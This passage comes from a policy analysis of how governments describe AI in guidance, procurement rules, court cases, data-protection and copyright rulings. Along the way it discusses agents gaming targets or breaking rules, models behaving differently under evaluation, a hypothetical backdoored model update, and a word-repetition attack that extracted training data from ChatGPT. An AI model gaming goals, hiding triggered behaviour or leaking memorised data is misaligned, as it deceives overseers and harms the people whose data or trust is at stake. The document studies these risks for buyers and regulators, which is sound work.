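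- **South Africa.** The draft built on a national AI framework from August 2024, according to Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). Whether the drafters also had staff guidance on hallucination is unclear.

The people drafting South Africa's national AI policy had presumably heard that chatbots invent references, so they more likely failed to check the references than didn't know the risk. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that Malatsi admitted his department had failed to spot the invented references before publication. At two minutes per reference, checking the South African bibliography would take a little over two hours, and checking ENISA's 492 footnotes would take two working days. A general warning leaves authors to find that time themselves. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality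 assurance", which suggests that checking was already somebody's job, at least officially.

These cases show that whatever warnings the authors had were not enough. They cannot show how often warnings work, because nobody reports the invented reference that an official deleted before publication. The number of public cases is roughly

*N* × *h* × (1 − *w*) × *d*,

where *N* is the number of documents that officials and consultants draft with AI, *h* is the share of drafts with an invented reference, *w* is the share of those that somebody corrects because of a warning, and *d* is the chance that an outsider notices the rest. Suppose outsiders notice every one. Ten public cases could then mean 20 faulty drafts and a warning that works half the time, or 2,000 faulty drafts and a warning that works 99.5 per cent of the time.

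Outsiders miss some of the errors in official documents. A journalist can discover in a minute that a cited study does not exist, but has to read a real study to discover that it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The second kind of error is therefore probably much more common than the public cases suggest.

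## How these descriptions of AI shape public buying

An official who misunderstands a chatbot may send one bad letter, but if the same misunderstanding gets into a contract, then for as long as the contract runs it determines what the supplier has to prove and what nobody checks.

A buying rule's link to a piece of guidance is documented if the rule cites the guidance, or if an announcement states that the guidance will become a buying rule. Similar wording alone is weaker evidence and can easily suggest influence where there is none, because both texts may draw on a third text or a common belief. The table lists six descriptions of AI and the rules for buyers in which they appear.

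| Where | Description of AI | Rule or clause | What someone must show | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A product whose weak points are data, bias and opacity | List of points for drafting requirements | Data quality, bias mitigation, the supplier's approach | What an agent does to reach a target |
| Ireland | An outside service that nobody has yet assessed | Generative AI blocked by default | Business case, risk assessment, usage policy, staff awareness | How the tool behaves after approval |
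| Netherlands | A service that may break privacy and copyright law | No uncontracted tools where the law is at risk | Legal compliance by provider and user | Accuracy, unless the law requires it |
| Japan | A technology whose risks depend on how officials build it into services | Risk guidebook merged into buying guidelines | Measures suited to each use and project stage | Risks that start with the model's developer |
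| European Union | A product that may endanger safety or rights | Model contract clauses | Risk management, data governance, logs, oversight, accuracy, security | Gaming of goals, unless someone lists it as a risk |
| United States | A truthful and neutral tool | Draft contract clause | Documentation, test methods, summaries of the system's steps | Whether those summaries are true |

### The British list of requirements

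In June 2025 a minister was asked in Parliament whether departments had guidance on buying and using "non-deterministic" AI, whose output can differ each time. The minister's answer, *Government Departments* (Clark, 2025), cites the Playbook and its section on buying AI, and adds that the Playbook puts emphasis on continuous monitoring of such systems. The government therefore regards the Playbook as its guidance for buyers, but the answer is not evidence that any contract follows it.

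The UK Government gives buyers 12 points to cover when they draft requirements, including data quality, bias, intellectual property, hidden costs and the risk of depending on one vendor. None covers how much the system's answers vary, which was the subject of the parliamentary question, or what an agent does when it can reach its target only by breaking a rule. A department buying an agent to chase unpaid invoices could cover all 12 points without learning whether the agent had threatened debtors during testing.

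The Playbook describes training data inconsistently, which weakens the point about data quality. Its passage on fairness refers to "vast amounts of unfiltered data scraped from the internet", but the government also describes the data as "carefully selected". A supplier asked about data quality could repeat the second phrase and offer no test results.

The UK Government also recommends a data ethics checklist for suppliers, which it says "will mitigate bias" and ensure that results are explainable. A checklist cannot do either by itself, and the Government accepts elsewhere in the Playbook that explainability "may not be possible for certain forms of machine learning". A company selling a language model would probably meet the explainability requirement by pointing to the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

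Two other British instruments focus on the supplier more than the system. According to the Playbook, the procurement note on transparency contains optional questions meant to identify where suppliers use AI in their bids and services. The answers could reveal that a contractor uses an agent, but not how the agent behaves. The government also planned to build a self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into its procurement frameworks. Companies would use it to report on their management practices.

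Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* shows how hard it can be to trace influence. It tells buyers to make sure they are "taking steps to align with best practice", a phrase also in the Playbook, and both documents summarise the same older guidelines in nearly the same words. The wording was clearly copied, but the overlap doesn't show in which direction. Crown Commercial Service also contributed to the Playbook, so the same people may have written both passages.

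Buyers with little technical knowledge will depend heavily on such lists. A 2026 workshop held by techUK, a trade association for technology companies, found that buyers lacked sufficient technical literacy and that procurement cycles designed for traditional software did not match the pace of AI, Wired-Gov reported. The second finding serves the interests of companies that sell to government more obviously than the first does.

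The planned update of the buying section had still not appeared in August 2026, and it may not improve the list much. The Government Digital Service said the update would help teams maintain "strong transparency and ethical standards", so the new version might not cover how agents behave.

### Blocking free tools by default

Ireland and the Netherlands first asked whether staff may use a tool that their organisation has no contract for. In *GenAI in the public sector*, Sanchez-Graells quotes both countries' positions and calls them responsible defaults.

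The Irish guidelines, updated in May 2025, recommend that departments restrict access to generative AI by default and make exceptions only for an approved business case. They say staff should not use it until the department has assessed the risks, adopted a policy and made staff aware of how to use it safely. The guidelines build on a 2023 recommendation by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

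The Dutch position is more narrowly legal. Guidance from the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, updated in December 2024, quotes a provisional position for central government that generative AI tools without a contract "do not generally comply demonstrably" with privacy and copyright law. Staff may not use them where there is a risk of breaking the law, unless both the provider and the user can show that they comply. The quoted passage still names Bard, ten months after Google dropped the name, probably because the position was written earlier.

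Both defaults place the burden of proof on whoever wants the tool. That works well against leaks of confidential material, since a contract can forbid the company to keep the text or train on it. It does much less to prevent errors, because a contract doesn't change the model. An Irish department that met every condition could still receive an invented reference.

Sanchez-Graells expects such bans to be hard to monitor and enforce. Staff can use free tools without telling anyone, and suppliers can add AI to software that a department already owns. The second problem, which he calls "AI creep", is especially hard to cover with a rule about uncontracted tools, because the department does have a contract. But it may have signed that contract before the AI feature existed, so the contract has no requirements for the feature.

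### From a guidebook to a buying rule

In Japan, an official explainer became part of the government's guidelines on buying AI. The Digital Agency's *Guidebook for Countering Risks of Using Text-Generating AI (α Version)* (2025) first appeared in May 2024 as a technical report for officials introducing generative AI into government information systems. In June 2025 the agency announced that it would integrate the content into the government's guidelines on procuring and using generative AI, and update it there.

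The guidebook usefully distinguishes AI embedded in a particular service from a model that a department uses through an API. A department using an API can write its own instructions and add its own checks, while one that buys a finished service has to ask the supplier what the instructions and checks are.

In its guidebook, the Digital Agency deliberately left out risks that belong to the developers of the underlying models, such as the origin of training data, and risks created by people who use the finished service, such as deepfakes. This was reasonable for readers who build services on someone else's model. But a model's tendency to take harmful shortcuts can also come from its training. A buyer who used only the guidebook's categories might treat that tendency as the developer's responsibility and never ask about it.

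The EU's model contract clauses, by contrast, are based on legal duties, which they turn into promises by the supplier. A community of public buyers revised them in 2025 to match the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for others. Their use is voluntary. The full version follows the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This fits Yorke's finding that the EU places many testing duties on the provider, while British documents mostly leave them with the public body. A duty to manage foreseeable risks could cover specification gaming, which researchers have described for years, but only if someone puts it on the list of risks for that contract.

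### The American draft clause

American guidance has come closest to setting contract terms. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI, in April 2025, and M-26-04, on "unbiased" AI, that December. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, followed with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

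Under the draft, contractors could use only "American AI systems", a term for which GSA cites M-25-22. GSA also cites a companion memorandum, M-25-21, for the impact assessment that agencies must complete, and Executive Order 14319 for the definition of a large language model. The draft never mentions M-26-04 by number, but its two "Unbiased AI Principles", truthfulness and neutrality, closely match that memorandum. This may be because both documents follow the executive order.

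Under one provision, if the government asks, the contractor must also make commercial efforts to ensure that the system implements, "to the maximum extent possible", any budget office directives on AI issued while the contract runs. A poor technical description in a later memorandum could therefore become the contractor's obligation without anyone amending the contract.

The truthfulness principle requires a system to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second requirement doesn't cover the most common kind of hallucination. When DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays for Adam Kalai, the model hadn't learned his date of birth, even though the information about it was complete and consistent. A better clause would require the system to decline to answer when it is unlikely to be right, and a supplier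 could demonstrate compliance with a test that deducts points for wrong answers.

GSA also wrote that a system "must not refuse" to produce output because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies, but that this does not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. These terms are consistent only if refusals come from outside the model, such as from a filter or an instruction in the context. But many refusals result from post-training, which changes the weights, so a supplier could remove every filter, as the clause seems to require, and still deliver a model that declines some requests.

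GSA's draft requires a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent to summarise its intermediate steps and decision points. The requirement rests on the same assumption as the American defence lexicon, that a model's account of its steps explains the result. GSA does not cite the lexicon and may have picked up this common belief elsewhere. The system must also give links and excerpts for the sources it used, which are easy to check. But the summary of decisions is the system's own report, and the draft does not require anyone to compare it with independent logs.

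The draft met strong resistance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in its comments, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that some faults were technical, while others reflected "deeper conceptual confusions". GSA first postponed the clause, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), then published a revised version on 17 June. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), requests comments by 3 August. It is not a final rule, so it does not require contractors to follow the clause.

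The revised clause covers only contracts in which a large language model processes government data. The law firm PilieroMazza describes the duties within that scope as far more detailed than before. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that may have no contract with the government. The government contractors' association PSC (2026) called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights once and may never find out who runs them.

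PubKGroup lists exceptions for AI embedded in commercial products and for incidental uses of language models. These spare agencies from negotiating over ordinary software such as word processors, but they also leave out much of the AI creep that worries Sanchez-Graells. The main requirements PubKGroup lists cover data ownership, a ban on using government data for training, access restrictions, foreign control and reporting incidents within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also mentions a protection for suppliers, which exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties. This could make it harder for an agency to find out how a developer trained or tested a model.

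### Whether anyone asks for evidence of misaligned behaviour

The British list, the Irish and Dutch conditions and GSA's first draft concentrate on data, bias, accuracy, law and security. None of them explicitly requires evidence about specification gaming or about agents that act outside their permissions. Individual tenders may be stricter, because buyers can add their own questions.

GSA's first draft comes closest to addressing specification gaming. It requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affect lawful use. The government may also run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety or anything else it chooses, and need not reveal the tests. Keeping them secret helps, because a developer cannot train a model to pass a test it has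 never seen. But testing is optional, and an agency unaware of specification gaming will not test for it.

The remedies in the draft are also narrower than the tests. GSA may suspend a system over performance problems, but the contractor must pay for its removal only if the agency ends the contract because the system was untruthful or biased. The draft takes its definition of a reportable incident from federal information security law, which mostly covers unauthorised harm to information or systems and breaches of security policy. If an agent used its legitimate permissions to close a thousand cases without reading them, the contractor might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

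A buyer could set a short, more useful requirement that the supplier run the agent 300 times on tasks where the easiest way to meet the target is a forbidden action, and report how often the agent took that action. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of no violations in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent on tasks like those.

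Such a test would give buyers a figure for comparing suppliers, but it would not prove that an agent is safe. An agent doing 10,000 equally tempting tasks a year could still misbehave nearly 100 times, and models may behave differently when they are being tested. Agents would still need tight permissions, and the six security agencies would still have reason to advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

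### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, worried about hidden behaviour in a model it had bought, but blamed the company that made it. The facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which also publishes the defence lexicon, agreed to pay Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, up to $200 million over two years to integrate AI across the department.

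That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its reasons were partly about values and partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The department rejected a contract term that was based on Anthropic's description of its model's abilities.

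In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Two months later, GSA's draft required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". The similar wording and the timing suggest a link, but GSA does not cite Hegseth's order, so a link has not been established.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation, on 3 March, was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence instead.

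| Michael's description | Evidence before the California court |
|---|---|
| Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic | A deployed model does not change; Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the models on these systems, or see the department's prompts |
| Claude is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models |

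The first description resembles the early British guidance that AI systems "learn based on the information you enter", though nothing in the court's order suggests that Michael got it from an official explainer. "Drift" also has a sound technical meaning: a fixed model does worse because the world has changed. A model that cannot recognise a new type of drone has drifted in this sense. But Anthropic would not have caused that, and any other company's model could have the same problem.

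Most of the evidence in the right-hand column came from Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government did not rebut this evidence and relied on the part describing how the department tests new models.

The government's argument then changed. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

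This version of the argument is technically much stronger. A developer decides what to reward in training, and could in principle train a model to behave well until some rare condition arises. The California court noted that the department and its contractors test every new model, and found no explanation in the record of why this would be insufficient. One available explanation was that agents may behave differently when evaluators are watching, as security agencies warn. The court accepted that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but objected that this was true of the whole industry and gave no reason to single out Anthropic.

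### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government. The law behind this designation, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The court read the law as aimed at covert acts, and held that openly insisting on contract terms was not one. It also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process.

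On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in the department's systems as a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It left it to the President and the Secretary of War to weigh the risks.

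The rulings contradict each other less in law than they appear to. The government had insisted that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts differed more in how they viewed a developer's influence over its model. In May, appeals judge Gregory Katsas had set aside the worry about a remote off switch and said, "The model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines".

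The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

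Refusal and sabotage are separate failures. A department can detect refusals by running the tasks it needs and counting how many the model declines, and it can choose another supplier if there are too many. The California court described a 2025 case in which the commercial version of Claude refused some of a health agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Sabotage would be deliberately hidden. The blocked tasks that the appeals court mentioned are good evidence that Claude sometimes refuses, but weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly corrupt an update. The government could reply that a company willing to refuse openly might later do so covertly, and that in wartime the department cannot wait for proof.

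The usual definitions of alignment give little help with this dispute. The defence lexicon's definition, for example, refers to human preferences or values without specifying whose. A Claude model that declined to select targets by itself would be aligned with its developer's intentions but not its user's. Whose intentions should count is the normative half of Gabriel's distinction. No test of the model can settle that question, but a contract can if both sides agree on the terms before they sign.

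There were milder remedies for the risk of a corrupted update. Under GSA's draft clause, published three days after the formal designation, contractors would make reasonable efforts to give the government at least 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. An agency could use that time to run its own secret tests on both versions and look for unexplained differences. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the California court found no sign that the department had seriously considered any. Thirty days of testing might still miss a well-hidden behaviour, but so might the tests on whatever model replaced Claude, and the designation did not make those tests stricter.

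## When a regulator's technical description decides a legal question

The Pentagon and Anthropic gave competing descriptions of Claude, and judges weighed them as evidence. A technical description has a more direct legal effect when it determines whether a law applies. For example, a person can use data protection law to demand changes to a language model only if the model contains personal data. The EU's AI Act covers a benefits office's scoring tool only if the tool is an AI system.

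### Hamburg's answer on personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German regulator, published *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper for companies and public authorities. It concludes that LLMs store no personal data.

The Commissioner's argument starts with tokens, the pieces into which software splits text before it reaches the model. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anybody. Training adds relations between the tokens. After "Mü", for example, "ller" becomes more probable than "he", which would complete the German word "Mühe" (effort). The Commissioner regards such relations as patterns in the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller.

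The legal argument builds on this. Under EU law, personal data is information that "relates to" an identified or identifiable person. The Commissioner reviewed rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had applied this test to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of the three refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

The Commissioner concludes from this that if a woman types her name into an authority's chatbot and gets a false statement about herself, she can demand access to the input and output, or their correction or erasure, but has no rights over the model. The Commissioner also concludes that an authority can keep an LLM on its own server without data protection law applying to the storage, and may use the model even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

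These rules are convenient for public bodies, which can't edit a commercial model's parameters and rarely know what it was trained on. They help the woman less. Correcting one answer doesn't change the model, so it may repeat the statement unless the authority adds a filter.

A personnel database clearly contains personal data, even though it stores numbers that stand for letters and no single letter refers to anyone. The token argument would imply that it contains none. Whether a system contains personal data depends on whether somebody can get the information back out.

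The example of "Mü" and "ller" also understates what a model learns, because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text in its context, not just the last token. If a model has learned a 50-token paragraph so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance of sampling the whole paragraph is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If it had learned only general patterns and gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance would be about one in a thousand trillion.

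The Commissioner writes that a model's knowledge is in its "embeddings", the vectors that represent tokens. In GPT-3, whose tokeniser the paper uses as an example, token embeddings make up only about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion parameters. Nearly all the others are in the layers that process those vectors in context, and these layers let the model continue a long passage.

### What researchers extracted from models

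Researchers had already recovered personal details from language models, and the Commissioner cites two of their papers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 passages, then looked for ones the model found unusually easy to predict. One method compared the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text, to screen out passages that were predictable only because they were repetitive. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data, and found that 604 were memorised. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details.

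In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions the model sometimes broke off and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. To find the copied text, the researchers searched nine terabytes of web text for matches at least 50 tokens long. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. About 17 per cent of the outputs in a sample contained memorised personal information.

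The Commissioner replies that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence. The Commissioner also argues that the $200 covered only the queries, which the Commissioner puts at 25 million, and not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text, and that breaking through a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. The last two points matter because, under EU law, a means of identifying people counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort.

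Coincidence could explain a matching name and town, but it is very unlikely to explain a matching passage of 50 tokens. The argument about effort is stronger, at least when applied to a department that rents a model and has never seen the training data. It is weak when applied to the developer, which has the data and may lawfully test its own model.

The Commissioner also describes memorisation as something observed in models "optimized for specific tasks through fine-tuning", meaning extra training on chosen examples. But the GPT-2 model that Carlini and colleagues tested had been pretrained on text and not fine-tuned. Users can also get personal data about famous people from a model without an attack. Most chatbots can give Angela Merkel's date of birth without searching the web, and a date of birth is personal data even if everyone knows it.

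Some false statements about people do fit the Hamburg account. When DeepSeek-V3 generated three false birthdays for Adam Kalai, it had no stored birthday that anyone could correct, so only rights over the output were useful.

A more technical defence is that models have too little room to store their training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, cites an estimate that LLMs store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, far less than the text it learned from. The model couldn't hold a complete copy, but 450 megabytes is enough for 4.5 million entries of 100 characters each, and a person's rights depend on only one of them. The Commissioner makes a similar mistake by stressing that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data.

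As a general statement about models, "no personal data is stored" is wrong. The paper's legal choice to disregard data that a user could extract only with disproportionate effort is defensible. That choice alone would have justified much of the advice to departments, but not denying people rights over the model when the developer itself can find the data.

### Opinion 28/2024 and later guidance

The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, gave a different answer in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024 says that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators should assess, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract data from the model. Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion to get a common European approach, according to SCL's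 *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024).

The Board uses the same threshold as the EDPS, an "insignificant" likelihood, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg made its claim about models in general, but the Board requires developers to show that it holds for each model, for example by attacking the model and documenting the results. This approach is sounder, though it doesn't give officials a simple yes or no.

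The Board also expects an organisation that deploys somebody else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. A department that relied on the Hamburg paper would see no reason to make that assessment.

The Danish regulator shared Hamburg's view, writing in 2023 that a model contains no personal data because it resembles a statistical report. But statistical reports can also reveal information about individuals, which is why statistical offices routinely suppress table cells that cover only one or two people.

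Other German authorities disagreed with Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's regulator updated its paper in October 2024, and A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports the regulator's view that numbers which encode data may identify a person. Providers must therefore check whether third parties could receive personal data in the output. The federal commissioner opened a consultation in July 2025 by stating that LLMs "can reproduce personal information verbatim" (BfDI, 2025). A federal ministry and a Hamburg school authority could therefore use the same model but get opposite descriptions of it from their regulators.

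*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and can see the output. The same model could then contain personal data for its developer but not for a department that uses it only to correct grammar. This fits the law's concern with realistic means of identification, but it makes a person's rights depend on who holds the model.

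### How courts answered the same question in copyright

Copyright law raises the same technical question, because a model that contains a song lyric may be an unlawful copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns nine German song lyrics and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

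OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and got recognisable but altered versions. They had switched off online search in the custom agents they built, so those agents could not have looked the lyrics up online.

OpenAI replied that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything. To show this, it wrote a riddle with 13 tasks, one of which was to give six times six as a number. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had needed no such steering to get the lyrics. It also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

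The judgment describes sampling and temperature more precisely than most official glossaries do. Its one error is to call the candidate tokens "logits", which are the scores the model gives those tokens, but this does not affect the ruling. More importantly, the court, LG München I, declined to choose between the parties' accounts of how memorisation works. OpenAI said its models only reflect patterns learned from all their data. The court found it enough that the lyrics could be reproduced from the parameters, even though they were there only as probabilities.

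The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which leaves out part of a recording but is still a copy. The analogy has limits, because an MP3 file returns the same recording every time, while a model cannot reproduce most of its training text. But the ruling covers only lyrics that someone had extracted from the model, so the court did not need the analogy to hold for the rest of the training text.

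The Munich court and the Hamburg regulator also applied different legal tests. The court held that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, whereas data protection law disregards methods that take disproportionate effort. A passage that only a research team could extract might therefore be a copy without being personal data. Better research on models would not remove this difference.

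The judgment is under appeal at Munich's higher regional court. GEMA has since won a second case, against the music generator Suno. Rath reported in July that Suno must pay damages (*Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the Munich court again treated memorisation as copying, and that this directly contradicts the English ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

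Getty, a picture agency, sued over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that the question at trial was whether bringing the model into the UK and distributing it there infringed Getty's copyright. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty did not argue that the model was or contained a copy of its photographs, but that the statute didn't require one. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that training had exposed the model to infringing copies but held that this did not make the model itself an infringing copy.

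The finding that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of Getty's works thus rested on a point that Getty had not contested. The judge did not say that image models never memorise, and an official who read the ruling as proof of that would be mistaken. In 2023, researchers tested the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered near-copies of about 100 of them, or roughly 0.03 per cent.

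IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge let Getty appeal on this point. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons had good reason to title its preview *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty argues only that no copy is necessary, the judges may never have to decide what the model contains.

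The EU's Court of Justice may avoid the question too. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Advocate General Szpunar, gave his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered the two questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He still analysed "the trained model in itself" in case the judges disagree.

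The remaining questions concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, reports that the Advocate General thinks this can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Retrieval is easier to judge because the retrieved articles enter the model's context as text, so judging it doesn't require a theory of what the model's parameters contain.

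### What counts as an AI system

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, wording close to the OECD's. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines at least give officials a text to debate, whereas British officials still have none on loss of control.

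The Commission divides the definition into seven elements and relies mainly on inference to separate AI from ordinary software. A system infers if it derives a model from data or reasons from encoded knowledge, provided it goes beyond "basic data processing", a phrase from the Act's explanatory text. Following only rules written by people does not count as inference.

"Inference" also has other technical meanings. Statisticians use the word for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Engineers use it for running a trained model on new input, and so does the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. An official who sees the word in a supplier's documents can't assume it has the Act's meaning.

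The guidelines exclude several kinds of system from the definition, including software that sorts records, calculates totals or draws charts. They also exclude chess programs that search through moves and score positions by hand-written rules, and simple predictors, such as a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal the past average. The most disputed exclusion is for systems that improve or approximate "mathematical optimisation", because the Commission gives linear and logistic regression as examples of established optimisation methods. It accepts that such systems can infer, but says they don't go beyond basic data processing. It considers a method's many years of use one sign of this.

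Logistic regression is a statistical model that estimates a probability from facts about a case. Software uses optimisation to fit the model to data, but the model itself is not an optimisation method. Describing it as one makes the exclusion ambiguous. Read narrowly, the exclusion covers only systems that speed up optimisation, such as a model that stands in for a slow physical simulation, but read broadly, it covers every tool based on linear or logistic regression.

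### A benefits office that scores claims

Suppose a benefits office wants to predict which new claims will turn out to be ineligible. Its software examines 50,000 past claims and arrives at the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), with *z* = −3 + 1.2*a* + 0.8*b*,

where *a* is 1 if the claimant moved house in the past year and *b* is 1 if the claimant has an irregular income. Otherwise they are 0. The software chose the three numbers by minimising −log *p* of the correct outcome, the same loss that developers use to train a language model. The office pays claims with a score under 20 per cent at once and holds the rest until the claimant sends more documents.

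| Claimant | *z* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moved nor has an irregular income | −3.0 | 5% | Paid |
| Has an irregular income | −2.2 | 10% | Paid |
| Moved | −1.8 | 14% | Paid |
| Moved and has an irregular income | −1.0 | 27% | Held |

A clerk could get the same results with a written rule to hold the claim of anyone who has moved and has an irregular income. That rule is not an AI system, because a person made it. If the office instead trained a small neural network on the same claims, and it also held only those in the last row, the network would almost certainly be an AI system. The logistic regression, which also delays payment to the claimant in the last row, is an AI system on the narrow reading of the guidelines but not on the broad one.

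The answer matters because an AI system that evaluates eligibility for benefits can count as high-risk. An office that built one would have to meet the requirements on which the EU's model contract clauses are based, such as risk management and human oversight. It would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and register the system in an EU database. A claimant could ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

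If the tool is not an AI system, the Act requires none of this. Data protection law would still give the claimant some protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. National law may also require the office to give reasons.

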